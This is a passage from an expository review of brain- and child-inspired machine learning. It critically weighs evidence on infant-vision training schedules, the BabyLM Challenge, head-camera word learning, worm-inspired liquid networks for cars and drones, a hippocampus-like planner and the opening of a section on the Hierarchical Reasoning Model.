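The first alteration is blur. For a picture w pixels wide and an eyesight fraction x, such as 20/600, the width of the blur in pixels is

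σ = 4 × (w ÷ 100) × (20/600) ÷ x

A picture 224 pixels wide gets a blur of about 9 pixels at 20/600 and 0.3 pixels at 20/20, which is barely visible.

The second alteration reduces contrast. Any picture is a sum of striped wave patterns, broad and fine, strong and weak. At a simulated age of t months, the schedule deletes every pattern weaker than

threshold = P × β × (1 − C) ÷ max(t ÷ λ, 1)

where P is the strength of the picture's strongest pattern and C is the measured contrast sensitivity at that age, on a scale from 0 to 1. The settings β and λ control how harsh the filter is at birth and how quickly it relaxes. Lu and colleagues tried values of β between 0.00005 and 0.0004. These sound tiny, but a few broad patterns carry most of the strength of a typical photograph, so even a low threshold removes a lot of detail.

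The third is a simple mixture of a grey and a coloured copy of the picture:

picture shown = (1 − S) × grey copy + S × coloured copy

where S rises from 0 at birth to 1 in adulthood.

The main network was an ordinary ResNet-50, which passed through its training pictures 300 times. In the balanced version of the schedule, each pass counted as two months, so the 25 years took 150 passes. Each pass counted as four months in the version that favoured accuracy and one month in the version that favoured shape, so the network spent more passes on poor-quality pictures in the shape version.

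### What the schedule improved

The largest effect was on shape bias, the preference for shape over texture. After training on 1.5 million pictures in the usual way, ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 34 per cent. The accuracy-favouring schedule raised it to 70 per cent, the balanced one to 83 and the shape-favouring one to 90. Adults score about 96. The accuracy-favouring schedule also raised accuracy on ordinary pictures from 63 to 65 per cent, while the balanced one lowered it by 4.3 points. The balanced schedule also increased shape bias in eight other network designs.

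Lu and colleagues then tested the balanced version on 16 kinds of degraded picture. When the degradation was severe, it was about twice as accurate as the ordinary network on noise, blur and bad weather, and three to four times as accurate on problems such as pixelation and compression.

It also did better against adversarial examples. At the strongest setting tested, accuracy rose from 17 to 40 per cent against one standard attack and from 11 to 39 against another. But this setting let the attacker change each pixel by only 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness level. Three of the other attacks were random noise, which isn't tailored to a network's weaknesses. Adversarially trained networks did well against the tailored attacks, but the balanced schedule was about twice as accurate on the harshest salt-and-pepper noise and took less than a quarter of the computing time.

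Lu and colleagues present the schedule as an alternative to scale, and their evidence on shape bias is good. The vision transformer with 22 billion weights reached 87 per cent, but it had trained on about 2,700 times as many pictures as the ResNet-50 that reached 90 per cent. Another test uses scenes whose parts form the outline of an animal or object. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with the shape-favouring schedule named the hidden shape 36 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the ordinary version and 21 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash, a large Google model that newer ones have since replaced. However, in the instruction printed in the paper, the large models are told to choose one of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, with no mention of a hidden shape, so a model that named the scene may also have noticed the shape.

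Neither result shows that the schedule can replace data as a way to make networks robust. On degraded pictures, Lu and colleagues compared their networks with others that had the same design and training set, not with networks trained on hundreds of millions of pictures.

### Whether the benefit is more than blur

Engineers have long blurred some training pictures at random as a form of data augmentation, the practice of adding altered copies to the training set. If this worked just as well, the explanation based on infancy would add little.

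Lu and colleagues have a fairly good answer, because their ordinary network already trained with random blur. They also tested the three alterations separately and in combination:

| Alterations that followed a child's development | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| Blur | 41% |
| Blur and colour | 44% |
| Contrast | 73% |
| Blur, contrast and colour | 85% |

Contrast had the largest effect, which was a surprise because earlier studies of this kind had concentrated on blur. It also improved robustness the most. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) trains networks without labels on videos of objects, with separate schedules for colour, sharpness and the smoothness of change over time. It reports that each schedule makes the networks more robust to corrupted pictures.

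To test whether order matters, Lu and colleagues shuffled the simulated ages, so that the network trained on the same range of blur, contrast and colour in random order. The chronological schedule produced a clearly higher shape bias. This is the best evidence that the progression itself helps, though it concerns shape bias and not accuracy on degraded images. Another caveat is that the chronological training ended on clear images, like those in the test, while the shuffled training included degraded ones throughout.

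A second experiment tested the order of blur more directly. Raj and Gandhi (2025), in *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, trained a ResNet-18 on the small pictures of CIFAR-10 for 200 passes. The pictures had a blur of 2 pixels for the first 13 passes and mostly 1 pixel for the next 27, and were mostly sharp for the remaining 160. To stop the network forgetting what it had learned, they kept mixing in the earlier levels of blur, each in proportion to the number of passes it had originally received. During the last 160 passes the mixture was therefore:

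strong blur: 13 ÷ 200 = 6.5%

weak blur: 27 ÷ 200 = 13.5%

sharp: 160 ÷ 200 = 80%

For four-fifths of its training, the network that imitated infancy was given one blurred picture in every five. Raj and Gandhi also tested this simpler method on its own. The table gives the percentage of pictures each network got wrong. The figures for corrupted pictures are averages over 15 kinds of corruption.

| Training | Clean pictures | Corrupted pictures |
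|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.4 | 24.6 |
| Blurred first, with earlier blur mixed in later | 6.6 | 17.6 |
| One picture in five blurred throughout | 6.2 | 18.0 |
| Blurred first, then only sharp | 20.2 | 23.5 |
| Sharp first, blurred later | 15.0 | 36.0 |
| Adversarial training | 6.2 | 16.3 |
| RandAugment | 5.0 | 18.8 |
| RandAugment and the blur schedule | 6.1 | 14.6 |

The schedule cut errors on corrupted pictures by 7.0 points, and plain blur augmentation cut them by 6.6. Raj and Gandhi count the 0.4-point difference as evidence for the early period of poor sight, but the margin is thin, and plain blur augmentation led to fewer errors on clean pictures. Without the later blurred pictures, the schedule lost most of its benefit. The network trained that way had a clean error of 20.2 per cent, which is hard to explain because it spent its last 180 passes on clean pictures. The result may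 therefore reflect a training problem more than the effect of infant-like vision.

Adversarial training, which is not based on child development, did better on both kinds of picture. It also reduced the success rate of a deliberate attack to 21 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for the blur schedule. Combining the schedule with RandAugment, which applies random alterations from a large set, gave the lowest error on corrupted pictures, but Raj and Gandhi did not try RandAugment with plain blur.

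For blur, the order of training adds almost nothing beyond what augmentation provides. The contrast schedule is more promising because its effect is larger and held up against a shuffled control. But it works by filtering weak patterns out of pictures, which Lu and colleagues call an approximation of infant sight. Both experiments changed the training pictures but not the architecture, so some of the poor generalisation that people attribute to architecture must come from training only on sharp pictures.

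### Learning language from 100 million words

Warstadt and colleagues organised the BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, to find out how much language a model can learn from as many words as a child encounters. Entrants may train on up to 100 million words in the main track or 10 million in a smaller one, using any architecture and training method. In the first round, about 56 per cent of the official training text was transcribed or scripted speech, and about 40 per cent was intended or suitable for children.

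The tests cover grammar, general knowledge and understanding of text. One of them, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. A model gets a pair right when it gives the correct sentence the higher probability.

The winning entries of 2023 used LTG-BERT, a transformer that combines several recent refinements to the standard design. On the competition's tests, they outperformed Llama 2, which Meta had trained on trillions of words. Much of the gap in grammar therefore closed even though the training imitated children's experience only in the number of words. Many other entrants tried a curriculum, which presents easier or more child-like material first, but Warstadt and colleagues judged these attempts largely unsuccessful. *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) gives a typical child-like order: speech to children, unscripted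 conversation, film subtitles, simple encyclopedia articles and finally books.

The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, combined two training objectives that some other models use separately. It learned both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. That year's competition also let entrants train on pictures with captions, since children learn words while looking at things. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that none of the entries that did so beat the organisers' own baseline models.

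Models that went through the text more times had also done better in 2024, so the organisers set a limit of about ten passes for 2025. They also added tests of likeness to people, such as whether the words a model finds surprising are those that slow human readers down. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, give these scores, where higher is better:

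| Model | Word limit | Language tasks | Likeness to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT, retrained as a baseline | 100 million | 62.7 | 24.2 |
| Simple Diffusion (winner, language tasks) | 100 million | 58.4 | 12.6 |
| CLASS-IT (winner, likeness) | 100 million | 52.9 | 20.4 |
| GPT-BERT, retrained as a baseline | 10 million | 57.3 | 13.4 |
| AMLM-Hard-Decay (winner, language tasks) | 10 million | 58.3 | 8.4 |
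| MoEP (winner, likeness) | 10 million | 53.2 | 31.5 |

Simple Diffusion learns to restore text from which many words are missing, and AMLM-Hard-Decay hides the words it currently predicts least accurately. MoEP divides its work among specialised sub-networks, and CLASS-IT is given extra training in following instructions. Curricula were again the most popular approach, but Charpentier and colleagues found that new objectives and architectures did best. No winner in the 100-million-word track beat the previous year's GPT-BERT.

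The 2025 round also tested conversation, another part of a child's experience. The winning model in that track wrote continuations of stories, and a Llama model scored them for coherence, readability and creativity. The winning model got 54.4 on the language tasks, against 54.1 for the baseline. This small gain relied on the Llama model, which was trained on far more text than any child hears. The word limit does not count that text.

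*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) set the rules for the fourth round. It dropped the tracks for pictures and conversation, partly because few people entered and the results were poor, and added one that combines English, Dutch and Chinese. GPT-BERT remained the model for entrants to beat.

In The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* (2025), a researcher whose group took part in 2024 is more positive about copying children and says that some inspiration from how people acquire language can improve learning. The winning entries give this only modest support. They show that the old way of building small models was inefficient, but a good score on grammar is far from a child's command of language. Some 2025 models came close to a Llama model with 70 billion weights on BLiMP, a grammar test, but scored well below it, and below people, on tests of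 understanding. Charpentier and colleagues concluded that 100 million words were too few for models to learn new tasks reliably from examples in a prompt, which large models do routinely.

### The same words in a different order

Competition entries differ in many ways at once, so Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024) ran a more controlled test in *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?* They trained GPT-2, a small standard language model, on 29 million words of recorded conversation between children and the people around them. Because they knew each child's age, they could present the conversations in the order a growing child would hear them.

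On a grammar test, the model scored 75.6 per cent when the conversations ran from the youngest child to the oldest, 77.6 in reverse order and 76.9 in random order. These differences are about as large as those between repeated runs. With standard training, the model scored lower on speech to children (78.3 per cent) than on the same amount of film subtitles (81.0) or the BabyLM mixture (82.9). Feng and colleagues conclude that children's efficiency probably comes more from how they learn than from the language they hear.

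Frank's later work describes one way in which children's learning differs. He used parents' reports of the words that 1,841 children could say, collected repeatedly between the ages of 8 and 36 months in English, Norwegian and Japanese. In his model, the odds that a child says a given word depend on age t:

odds = constant × t^κ

where the constant depends on the child and the word. If κ were 1, children would simply accumulate experience, and the odds would double when their age doubled. Frank's estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. At 10.6, doubling the age multiplies the odds by about 1,500. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while an older child can pick up "ibex" from a single trip to the zoo.

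Frank then trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, roughly the amount a three-year-old has heard. The models' κ stayed close to 1, so each new word of training text helped the models no more late in training than early on.

The two figures are not perfectly comparable. Parents report what a child says, which also depends on control of the mouth and willingness to talk, and a child's memory and attention mature while GPT-2's architecture stays fixed. That maturation may help explain the gap, because a simple-to-complex order could help only a learner that changes as it grows. Children may also use the words they know to work out new ones. Under either explanation, much of the gap comes from the learner, but neither requires a network built like the cortex.

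### Learning from a child's head camera

Transcripts leave out what the child was looking at. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 60 hours of video from a camera on one child's head, paired with the words spoken at the time. The network learned to give a picture and a word similar representations when they occurred together and different ones when they did not. *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (Frank, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that, given a word, the network could choose the matching picture from several, both in frames from the child's own video and in photographs of objects it had never seen.

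This was an important early demonstration that a general learning method can extract some word meanings from a child's actual surroundings. It covered only names of visible objects, so it did not show that the network could learn verbs or grammar. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (Vong and Lake, 2025) extended the work to three children and about seven times as much data. The method worked again, but its accuracy varied between the children's recordings.

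Frank and colleagues have since trained models on 2,441 hours of English-language video from 48 children, which is about seven months of experience at their estimate of 4,000 waking hours a year. Their best model chose the right photograph out of four 81.6 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing. But it used a vision network that had already been trained on about 1.7 billion internet pictures. When the vision network was trained only on the children's video, accuracy was far lower, even on test frames from similar video. The speech in the recordings was enough for the model to learn many object names, provided that its vision network had been trained on other images.

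Most of the useful information was in the roughly 10 per cent of remarks that, by an automatic count, referred to something visible at that moment. A model trained on just those remarks scored 88.8 per cent, higher than the one trained on everything. Children follow a speaker's gaze and pointing, which may help them find these moments, whereas another AI system selected them for this model.

Vision is therefore the weak point, and Aw and colleagues made progress on it with a standard vision transformer and a new training objective. Their network receives one frame of a child's video and a tenth of another frame from less than half a second later, and has to predict the rest of the later frame. The first frame shows what things look like, so the network needs the few patches from the later frame mainly to work out what moved.

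The researchers use the trained network by making a small change to its input and comparing its predictions before and after. For example, they shift one patch of a cup and check which other parts of the picture the network predicts will move with it. Those parts belong to the cup, so they give its outline without any human labels. After training on 868 hours of video, the network correctly picked the further of two points more than 90 per cent of the time, and it found objects about as well as several systems trained on labelled pictures.

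The network did nearly as well on most tasks with 132 hours of video from a single child. Putting that video in order of the child's age made little difference. Versions with a different objective, which hid equal shares of both frames, did much worse on the same video. This suggests that performance depends more on what the network has to predict than on its architecture or the order of its experience.

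Some of the saving in data came from the procedures for finding objects and judging distance, which the researchers designed. Aw and colleagues suggest that evolution may have given children similar procedures, or that children may learn them. Their network also cannot name anything it sees, and nobody has yet combined it with a model that learns words to test whether it provides the vision that Frank and colleagues' model had to get from internet data.

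## Small controllers modelled on animal nervous systems

The nematode *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, finds food and escapes danger with only 302 neurons. Researchers at MIT and two Austrian institutes have drawn on its nervous system to build small networks that steer cars and drones. They claim that these networks cope with unfamiliar surroundings better than ordinary ones, and that people can tell what each neuron is doing. Researchers claimed only the first of these benefits for networks fitted to brain recordings or built like the visual cortex.

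### A neuron that changes speed

The worm-inspired controllers are recurrent networks, which carry activity over from one moment to the next and can therefore use earlier frames of a video to interpret the current one. A neuron's time constant sets how quickly its activity responds to a change. In older networks of this kind the time constant stays the same whatever the input. Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2020), in *Liquid Time-constant Networks*, made it depend on the input, which is why they call the networks liquid. For a single neuron, the equation is

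dx/dt = −[1/τ + f(x, I)] × x + f(x, I) × A

where x is the neuron's activity, I is its input and τ is a fixed time constant. Training shapes the function f, which is larger for inputs that affect the neuron strongly. The first term pulls the activity towards zero and the second pulls it towards the level A. Because f appears in both, a strong input changes where the activity is heading and also how fast it gets there. The effective time constant is

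1 ÷ (1/τ + f)

Suppose τ is 5 seconds, A is 1 and a weak input gives f = 0.05. The effective time constant is then 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4 seconds, and the activity settles at 0.05 ÷ 0.25 = 0.2. If a bend in the road then raises f to 0.8, the time constant drops to 1 second and the activity starts to climb towards 0.8. Its rate of change is −1 × 0.2 + 0.8 = 0.6 per second, so after a tenth of a second it reaches about 0.26. The computer then recalculates f and takes the next step.

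All these small steps take time to compute. A later version, the closed-form continuous-time network (CfC), replaces them with one formula:

x(t) = σ(−f × t) × g + [1 − σ(−f × t)] × h

Here g and h are the outputs of two small networks, t is the elapsed time, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The neuron blends g and h, and f controls how fast the blend shifts from one to the other. *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* (2026), a survey, reports that the CfC is as accurate as the original and needs much less computation. The CfC looks less like a biological neuron than the original does, and more like the LSTM (long short-term memory), a standard recurrent network from 1997 that uses learned gates to control what it stores and forgets.

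### Wiring loosely based on a worm

A neural circuit policy arranges liquid neurons in four layers. Sensory neurons receive the input and pass it to interneurons, which connect to command neurons. The command neurons drive motor neurons, which produce the output. *Brain-Inspired Deep Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) describes the features of the worm's nervous system that this design imitates. Nearly 90 per cent of the possible connections between the worm's neurons are absent. Those that exist run mostly one way at the input and output ends, with many loops between interneurons and command neurons.

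An earlier design copied the worm more closely. *Neuronal Circuit Policies* (Lechner, 2018) took a model of the circuit that makes the worm back away from a tap and adjusted the properties of its neurons and connections until it could do other jobs, such as parking a small rover. The adjusted circuit performed about as well as deep networks on these tasks.

The later controllers keep only the general pattern of the worm's wiring. *Robust flight navigation out of distribution with liquid neural networks* (Chahine, Hasani and colleagues, 2023) used such controllers to fly drones and treated the random seed for the connections as a setting to tune. The real worm's wiring is more specific. *Biological connectomes as a representation for the architecture of artificial neural networks* (2022) describes movement circuits that repeat along its body, in which the neurons that contract a muscle on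 one side also inhibit the opposite muscle. A good control for the worm-like pattern would have the same neurons and number of connections, but with the connections placed without regard to the worm's wiring.

### Keeping a car in its lane

In *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (2020), Lechner, Hasani and colleagues used a neural circuit policy to steer a car from camera images. An ordinary convolutional network first reduces each image to 32 numbers. These feed 19 control neurons, which compute the steering command through 253 connections. Connecting every input and every neuron to all 19 neurons would take 32 × 19 + 19 × 19 = 969 connections, so the controller uses about a quarter of the possible connections.

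Road tests compared the worm-inspired system with a purely convolutional network, an LSTM and a recurrent network with fixed time constants, all much larger. According to Yuan (2020), the complete system was 63 times smaller than the convolutional network, and its control part was 970 times sparser than the LSTM and 241 times sparser than the network with fixed time constants. The network with fixed time constants is the closest to a matched control for the liquid neuron, but because it is also larger, the comparison doesn't isolate the neuron's effect.

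In a passive test, the networks predicted a human driver's steering from recordings made on public roads. In an active test, they drove a real car around a private track, which was narrower than a public road and had no lane markings. None of the networks trained on public roads, including the worm-inspired controller, drove well there, so Lechner and colleagues trained them again on recordings of a person driving on the track.

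The researchers then added random noise to the camera pictures at three strengths and counted crashes. The LSTM had made the best predictions in the passive test but could not drive properly with this noise, which is a useful warning against judging a controller by its accuracy on recordings. Lechner and colleagues found their own controller more robust than the much larger networks, but an LSTM trained on noisy pictures, as Geirhos and colleagues' classifiers were, would have been harder to beat.

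### How much comes from having 19 neurons

Lechner and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that people can understand the controller. The first is attention maps, which mark the parts of a picture that most affect the network. In AIhub's *new sparse rnn architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020), Ramin Hasani says that the network concentrates on the kerb and the horizon. The second is plots of single neurons' activity during a drive. Hasani says that these let the researchers identify every cell's role in any driving decision, and that this is impossible in larger deep networks.

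The attention maps describe the convolutional front end, which is not modelled on the worm. They are produced by VisualBackProp, a method that works on any convolutional network. It averages the activity in each convolutional layer, enlarges the average from the last layer, multiplies it by the average from the layer before, and repeats this back through the layers until the map is the size of the picture. The whole system has about 75,000 adjustable values, and the 253 connections can account for only a small fraction of them, even with several values each. Most of what the system has learned is therefore in the part that people cannot read neuron by neuron. If the front end encodes a shadow as a kerb, the 19 neurons may respond sensibly to that signal and still steer the car off the road.

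The plots of single neurons do concern the worm-inspired part. Lechner and colleagues plotted the activity of 13 of its cells against the steering command, with colours for left and right turns, and did the same for 64 cells of the LSTM. Thirteen plots are few enough to study in an afternoon. But the two networks differ in both the type and the number of neurons, so we can't tell which made the difference. An LSTM with 19 cells might be nearly as easy to follow.

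Two features of the design, besides its small size, may make the network easier to read. Each neuron has a time constant, which researchers can plot along the road to see where the neuron reacts quickly or slowly. The wiring is also sparse, with 253 connections among 19 neurons, so each neuron has about 13 incoming connections on average instead of the 51 it would have with full wiring. Sparse wiring can make larger networks easier to read too, and other researchers have tried it in language models. Much of this network's readability still comes from its very small job, which is to turn 32 numbers into one steering angle.

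### Flying a drone to a chair

The drone study is a better test of generalisation, because the surroundings changed and the networks got no further training. Chahine and colleagues had each network fly a drone from about 10 metres away to within 2 metres of a red camping chair, using only the camera, and keep the chair in the centre of the picture for 10 seconds.

A human pilot flew the training flights in a wood. The researchers cut long flights between five targets into separate approaches, and varied the brightness, contrast and colour of the pictures. They also made artificial flights by taking progressively tighter crops of a still photograph, so that the target seemed to drift to the centre and grow. This increased the training data more than 2.5-fold. Finally, they trained each network further on approaches to a single target. The training pictures came from summer, autumn and winter,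 so they included seasonal change but no city scenes.

All six networks had the same convolutional front-end design. Two were liquid networks, the neural circuit policy and a sparsely wired CfC. Of the other four, GRU-ODE and ODE-RNN also use differential equations, and the TCN handles time by convolution. Each network controlled 40 flights in each place. The patio had other chairs as distractions, some of them red.

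| Network | Training wood | Nearby wood | City lawn | City patio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CfC | 85% | 95% | 90% | 67.5% |
| Neural circuit policy | 100% | 95% | 57.5% | 52.5% |
| LSTM | 82.5% | 92.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| ODE-RNN | 62.5% | 82.5% | 17.5% | 25% |
| GRU-ODE | 50% | 17.5% | 32.5% | 17.5% |
| TCN | 7.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The CfC's lead in the city is too large to dismiss as chance variation between flights. On the lawn it reached the chair 36 times out of 40, against 25 for the LSTM. The neural circuit policy did slightly worse than the LSTM on the lawn but much better on the patio. So the neural circuit policy, which uses the full differential equation, generalised less well than the CfC, which replaces the equation with a formula. The poor scores of GRU-ODE and ODE-RNN also suggest that modelling time continuously is not enough by itself.

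Other tests gave similar results. From 20 metres, twice the training distance, the CfC succeeded in nine flights out of ten, the neural circuit policy in five and the LSTM in none. On a course of three chairs with distracting objects nearby, the CfC finished 14 of 20 runs (70 per cent) and the LSTM finished 30 per cent. But when a black curtain hid half of the chair, the CfC's success rate fell by about 30 per cent, while the neural circuit policy's did not change.

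Chahine and colleagues attribute the advantage to liquid networks' ability to capture cause and effect. They argue that, under mild conditions on f, the liquid equation has the form of a dynamic causal model, which neuroscientists use to describe how inputs and connections influence activity. But a network governed by an equation of this form can still learn the wrong cause and respond to the trees behind the chair. The flights provide much better evidence than this theoretical argument does that these networks responded to the chair.

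The comparison has two gaps. The researchers tuned every design with the same automatic procedure, which is fair, but they seem to have flown only one trained copy of each. If so, the forty flights show how performance varies with wind and light, but not how it varies between training runs. Chahine and colleagues also left out large vision networks already trained on many kinds of scene. They accept that large models can generalise well, but excluded them because a drone's small computer could not run them. That is a good reason to want a compact controller, but it means the study tested liquid networks only against other small ones.

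The flights also show the limits of attention maps as explanations. In some failed flights, the LSTM's map showed that its front end had found the chair, yet the drone flew somewhere else. A person who relied on the map would have predicted success. Adding altered pictures to the training data also made the maps much clearer for every network, so a map's clarity depends partly on that data.

No outside group seems to have repeated the lane-keeping drives or the drone flights. Quach, Chahine and colleagues, in *Gaussian Splatting to Real World Flight Navigation Transfer with Liquid Networks*, trained liquid networks in one realistic simulation of an indoor scene, then flew them outdoors from target to target. This supports the original claim, but the team included several of the original researchers. *Brain-Inspired Deep Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving Systems* built another driving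 system on neural circuit policies. *Accuracy, Memory Efficiency and Generalization* (2025) and *Comparative Analysis of Liquid Neural Networks and LSTM for Sequential Pattern Recognition* (2026) compare liquid networks with ordinary recurrent ones more generally. Results on other tasks cannot confirm the success rates on the lawn and the patio.

### What remained in the language models

The inventors of liquid networks founded a company, Liquid AI, which makes language models small enough to run on phones and laptops. *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* presents the company's LFM2 models as a design inspired by liquid networks, with billions of weights. Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) shows that the design keeps little from the worm's nervous system.

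The company used an automatic search to choose the architecture. It trained candidate models on the same reference data, scored them on more than 50 tests of language ability, and measured their speed and memory use on a Samsung phone and an AMD laptop processor. The candidates could include CfC layers and several other ways of handling sequences. At every model size, the search selected a simpler mixture, in which most layers were gated short convolutions and a few used attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer use earlier text.

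A gated short convolution computes three lists of numbers, B, C and h, from its input. It multiplies B by h, takes a weighted sum of the result over three neighbouring tokens, and multiplies that sum by C. Since B and C are computed from the input, how much of each signal gets through depends on the text.

| Worm-inspired controller | LFM2 |
|---|---|
| The input controls how strongly the neuron responds | Kept, in the form of the gates B and C |
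| Differential equation with a variable time constant | Replaced by a weighted sum over three tokens |
| Memory held in the neurons' continuing activity | Replaced by attention to earlier tokens |
| Four sparse layers in the worm's order | Replaced by a stack of 16 to 30 standard layers |

The one surviving feature, gating, is not specific to the worm, since LSTMs had gates two decades before liquid networks. The search is also a fairer test than most comparisons of brain-inspired designs, because Liquid AI ran it and had good reason to want the liquid neuron to win. The company found that more elaborate sequence layers did not improve overall quality within the same speed and memory limits, and usually made the models slower or increased their memory use. This does not contradict the drone results, because written language does not unfold in continuous time and the search selected for speed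 on a phone.

The final design improves efficiency. On a Samsung Galaxy S25, the LFM2 model with 1.2 billion weights generates about 70 tokens a second after a 1,000-token prompt, compared with 55 for Meta's Llama 3.2 of similar size and 67.5 for Google's Gemma 3. But the LFM2 models still trained on 10 to 12 trillion tokens, tens of thousands of times as much language as a child hears.

Some researchers are still trying to use liquid neurons in larger models. *Liquid Gated Attention* (2026) derives a gate from a simplified form of the liquid equation and builds it into an attention layer to make the layer less sensitive to noise.

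### A planner modelled on the hippocampus

*Neural sampling from cognitive maps enables goal-directed imagination and planning* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes another small system, a planner from Graz University of Technology, Tsinghua University and Italy's National Research Council. It is modelled on the hippocampus, a part of the mammalian brain that supports memory and navigation. Before a rat runs to a known goal, neurons in its hippocampus often fire in a sequence that traces a possible route, and the route varies from one occasion to the next.

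The planner combines three ideas from this research. The first is a cognitive map, which gives every situation a position s, written as a list of numbers. The planner learns how each action changes the position:

predicted next position = s + V × action

It also learns a table W that works in the opposite direction, from a change in position to the actions that would produce it. For a goal at position s*, the usefulness of each action is

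usefulness = W × (s* − s)

Suppose the planner is at (2, 1) on a flat map and the goal is at (5, 1). The difference is (3, 0), so a step to the right scores 3, a step up scores 0 and a step to the left scores −3. The planner can move without first calculating the whole route. Each connection changes according to the activity at its two ends and the prediction error, so learning doesn't need backpropagation.

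The second idea is to sample possible futures at random. The planner adds a random number to each score, rules out impossible actions and picks the highest score that remains. It then chooses again from the predicted position, without carrying out the action. Each run can produce a different imagined route, and the planner often corrects a wrong turn later because it keeps steering towards the goal.

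The third is a compositional code, which describes a situation by its parts. The planner can then place a new situation on the map if the parts are familiar.

In the first of three tasks, Lin and colleagues had the planner explore a square arena, but it never entered one quarter. Its imagined routes still crossed that quarter, and they bent around obstacles much as the recorded routes of rats do. This is extrapolation, which Hasson and colleagues' small networks could not do on a sine wave. But Lin and colleagues supplied a formula that gives a position for every point in the arena, including the unexplored quarter, so most of the generalisation came from geometry they had built in.

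In the second task, the planner had to find short routes through a random network of 32 points after exploring it in 200 random walks of 32 steps each. Most of its routes were the shortest possible or close to it. On networks of up to 160 points, three conventional search programs always found the shortest routes, while the planner's were slightly longer. The planner examined far fewer points, but that count leaves out the 1,000 random walks it first needed to learn the larger maps. It could also switch to a new goal without starting again.

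In the third task, the planner had to take apart a silhouette made of small blocks. It trained on silhouettes of five blocks and then solved almost all new silhouettes of eight. It did better than a deep network trained by trial and error and a standard planning method that simulates up to 1,920 moves before each decision. The same map also let it stop at a partly dismantled shape or build a new one by adding blocks.

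Here too the researchers built in much of the solution. They supplied the planner with a list of the blocks that would fit at every imagined step, though its main rivals also got this help. They also gave it a rule that favours squares on the edge of the silhouette, because blocks that stick out leave fewer ways to go wrong. After training, W only records which squares each block covers. The planner's formula scores each fitting block by counting the empty squares next to each of its squares, adds some noise and removes the block with the highest score. A programmer could write that rule in a few lines without a cognitive map, much as Attias and colleagues replaced recordings from mice with a rule about pixels. The planner did learn from examples which squares each block covers, but the most important control is the rule alone with the same noise.

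This simplicity also makes the planner easy to interpret. Anyone can see the shape of each block in W and work out why one action scored higher than another. As with the 19 neurons that steer a car, this depends on the problem being small and the calculation simple. Even at this scale, a U-shaped obstacle can trap the planner because the way out leads away from the goal, and the extra noise needed to escape may make its behaviour less stable.

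Graz University of Technology (2026) states that the planner is not meant to rival large language models and that the work is at a fairly early stage. The university suggests using it in robots and other devices that must plan with little power. The university also says the planner uses much less energy than deep networks, but the published comparisons measure search effort, delay and success, not energy use.

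## The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The designers of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) are more ambitious than those of the hippocampus-like planner. According to Fortune (2025), they developed HRM at Tsinghua University's brain lab and believe it can surpass transformers entirely. Their company, Sapient Intelligence in Singapore, published it in June 2025. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* that the network, which has only 27 million weights, learned to solve hard puzzles from about 1,000 examples and beat much larger language models. If the brain-inspired design explains that result, HRM is strong evidence that copying the brain improves both generalisation and data efficiency. Several groups have since analysed the model to test that explanation.

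### ARC-AGI puzzles

The most famous of HRM's tests is ARC-AGI, a collection of puzzles that François Chollet introduced in 2019 to measure how well a system copes with problems it has not met before. Each task gives two or three pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply that rule to a new grid. In this invented example, digits stand for colours, 0 is black and a slash marks the end of a row:

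| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First example | 0 0 0 / 2 0 0 / 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 / 2 2 2 / 0 0 0 |
| Second example | 0 0 5 / 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 | 5 5 5 / 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 |
| Test | 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 0 7 0 | ? |

The coloured square spreads along its row, so the answer is 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 7 7 7. Neither example contains colour 7 or anything in the bottom row, so copying an earlier answer would not work. Real grids can be as large as 30 by 30. An answer counts only if every square is right, and the solver gets two attempts.

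ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of the same type of task, followed in 2025. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of interactive games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. Some ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 tasks are public, but ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, keeps others offline to check developers' claims.

### Slow and fast modules

Wang and colleagues took three ideas from neuroscience: the cortex is a hierarchy of areas, higher areas work on slower timescales than lower ones, and feedback lets the brain refine its representations repeatedly. HRM has a slow module, which is supposed to plan, and a fast module, which is supposed to work out the details. Each has a state, which is a list of numbers that the module updates:

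fast state: z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x)

slow state: z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L)

where x is the puzzle. The fast module makes two updates and the slow module makes one, and this cycle happens twice. An output layer then turns the slow state into an answer.

Wang and colleagues compare the two speeds to brain rhythms, with slow theta waves at 4 to 8 cycles a second and fast gamma waves at 30 to 100. They add in a footnote that the modules are abstractions that do not map directly onto these frequencies. The modules' internal structure resembles cortex even less, because each is a four-layer transformer much like those in language models.

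The two speeds also have an engineering purpose, which is to keep the network's later steps useful. An ordinary recurrent network tends to settle into a steady state after a few steps, and further steps change very little. In HRM, each update of the slow state gives the fast module a new problem to work on.

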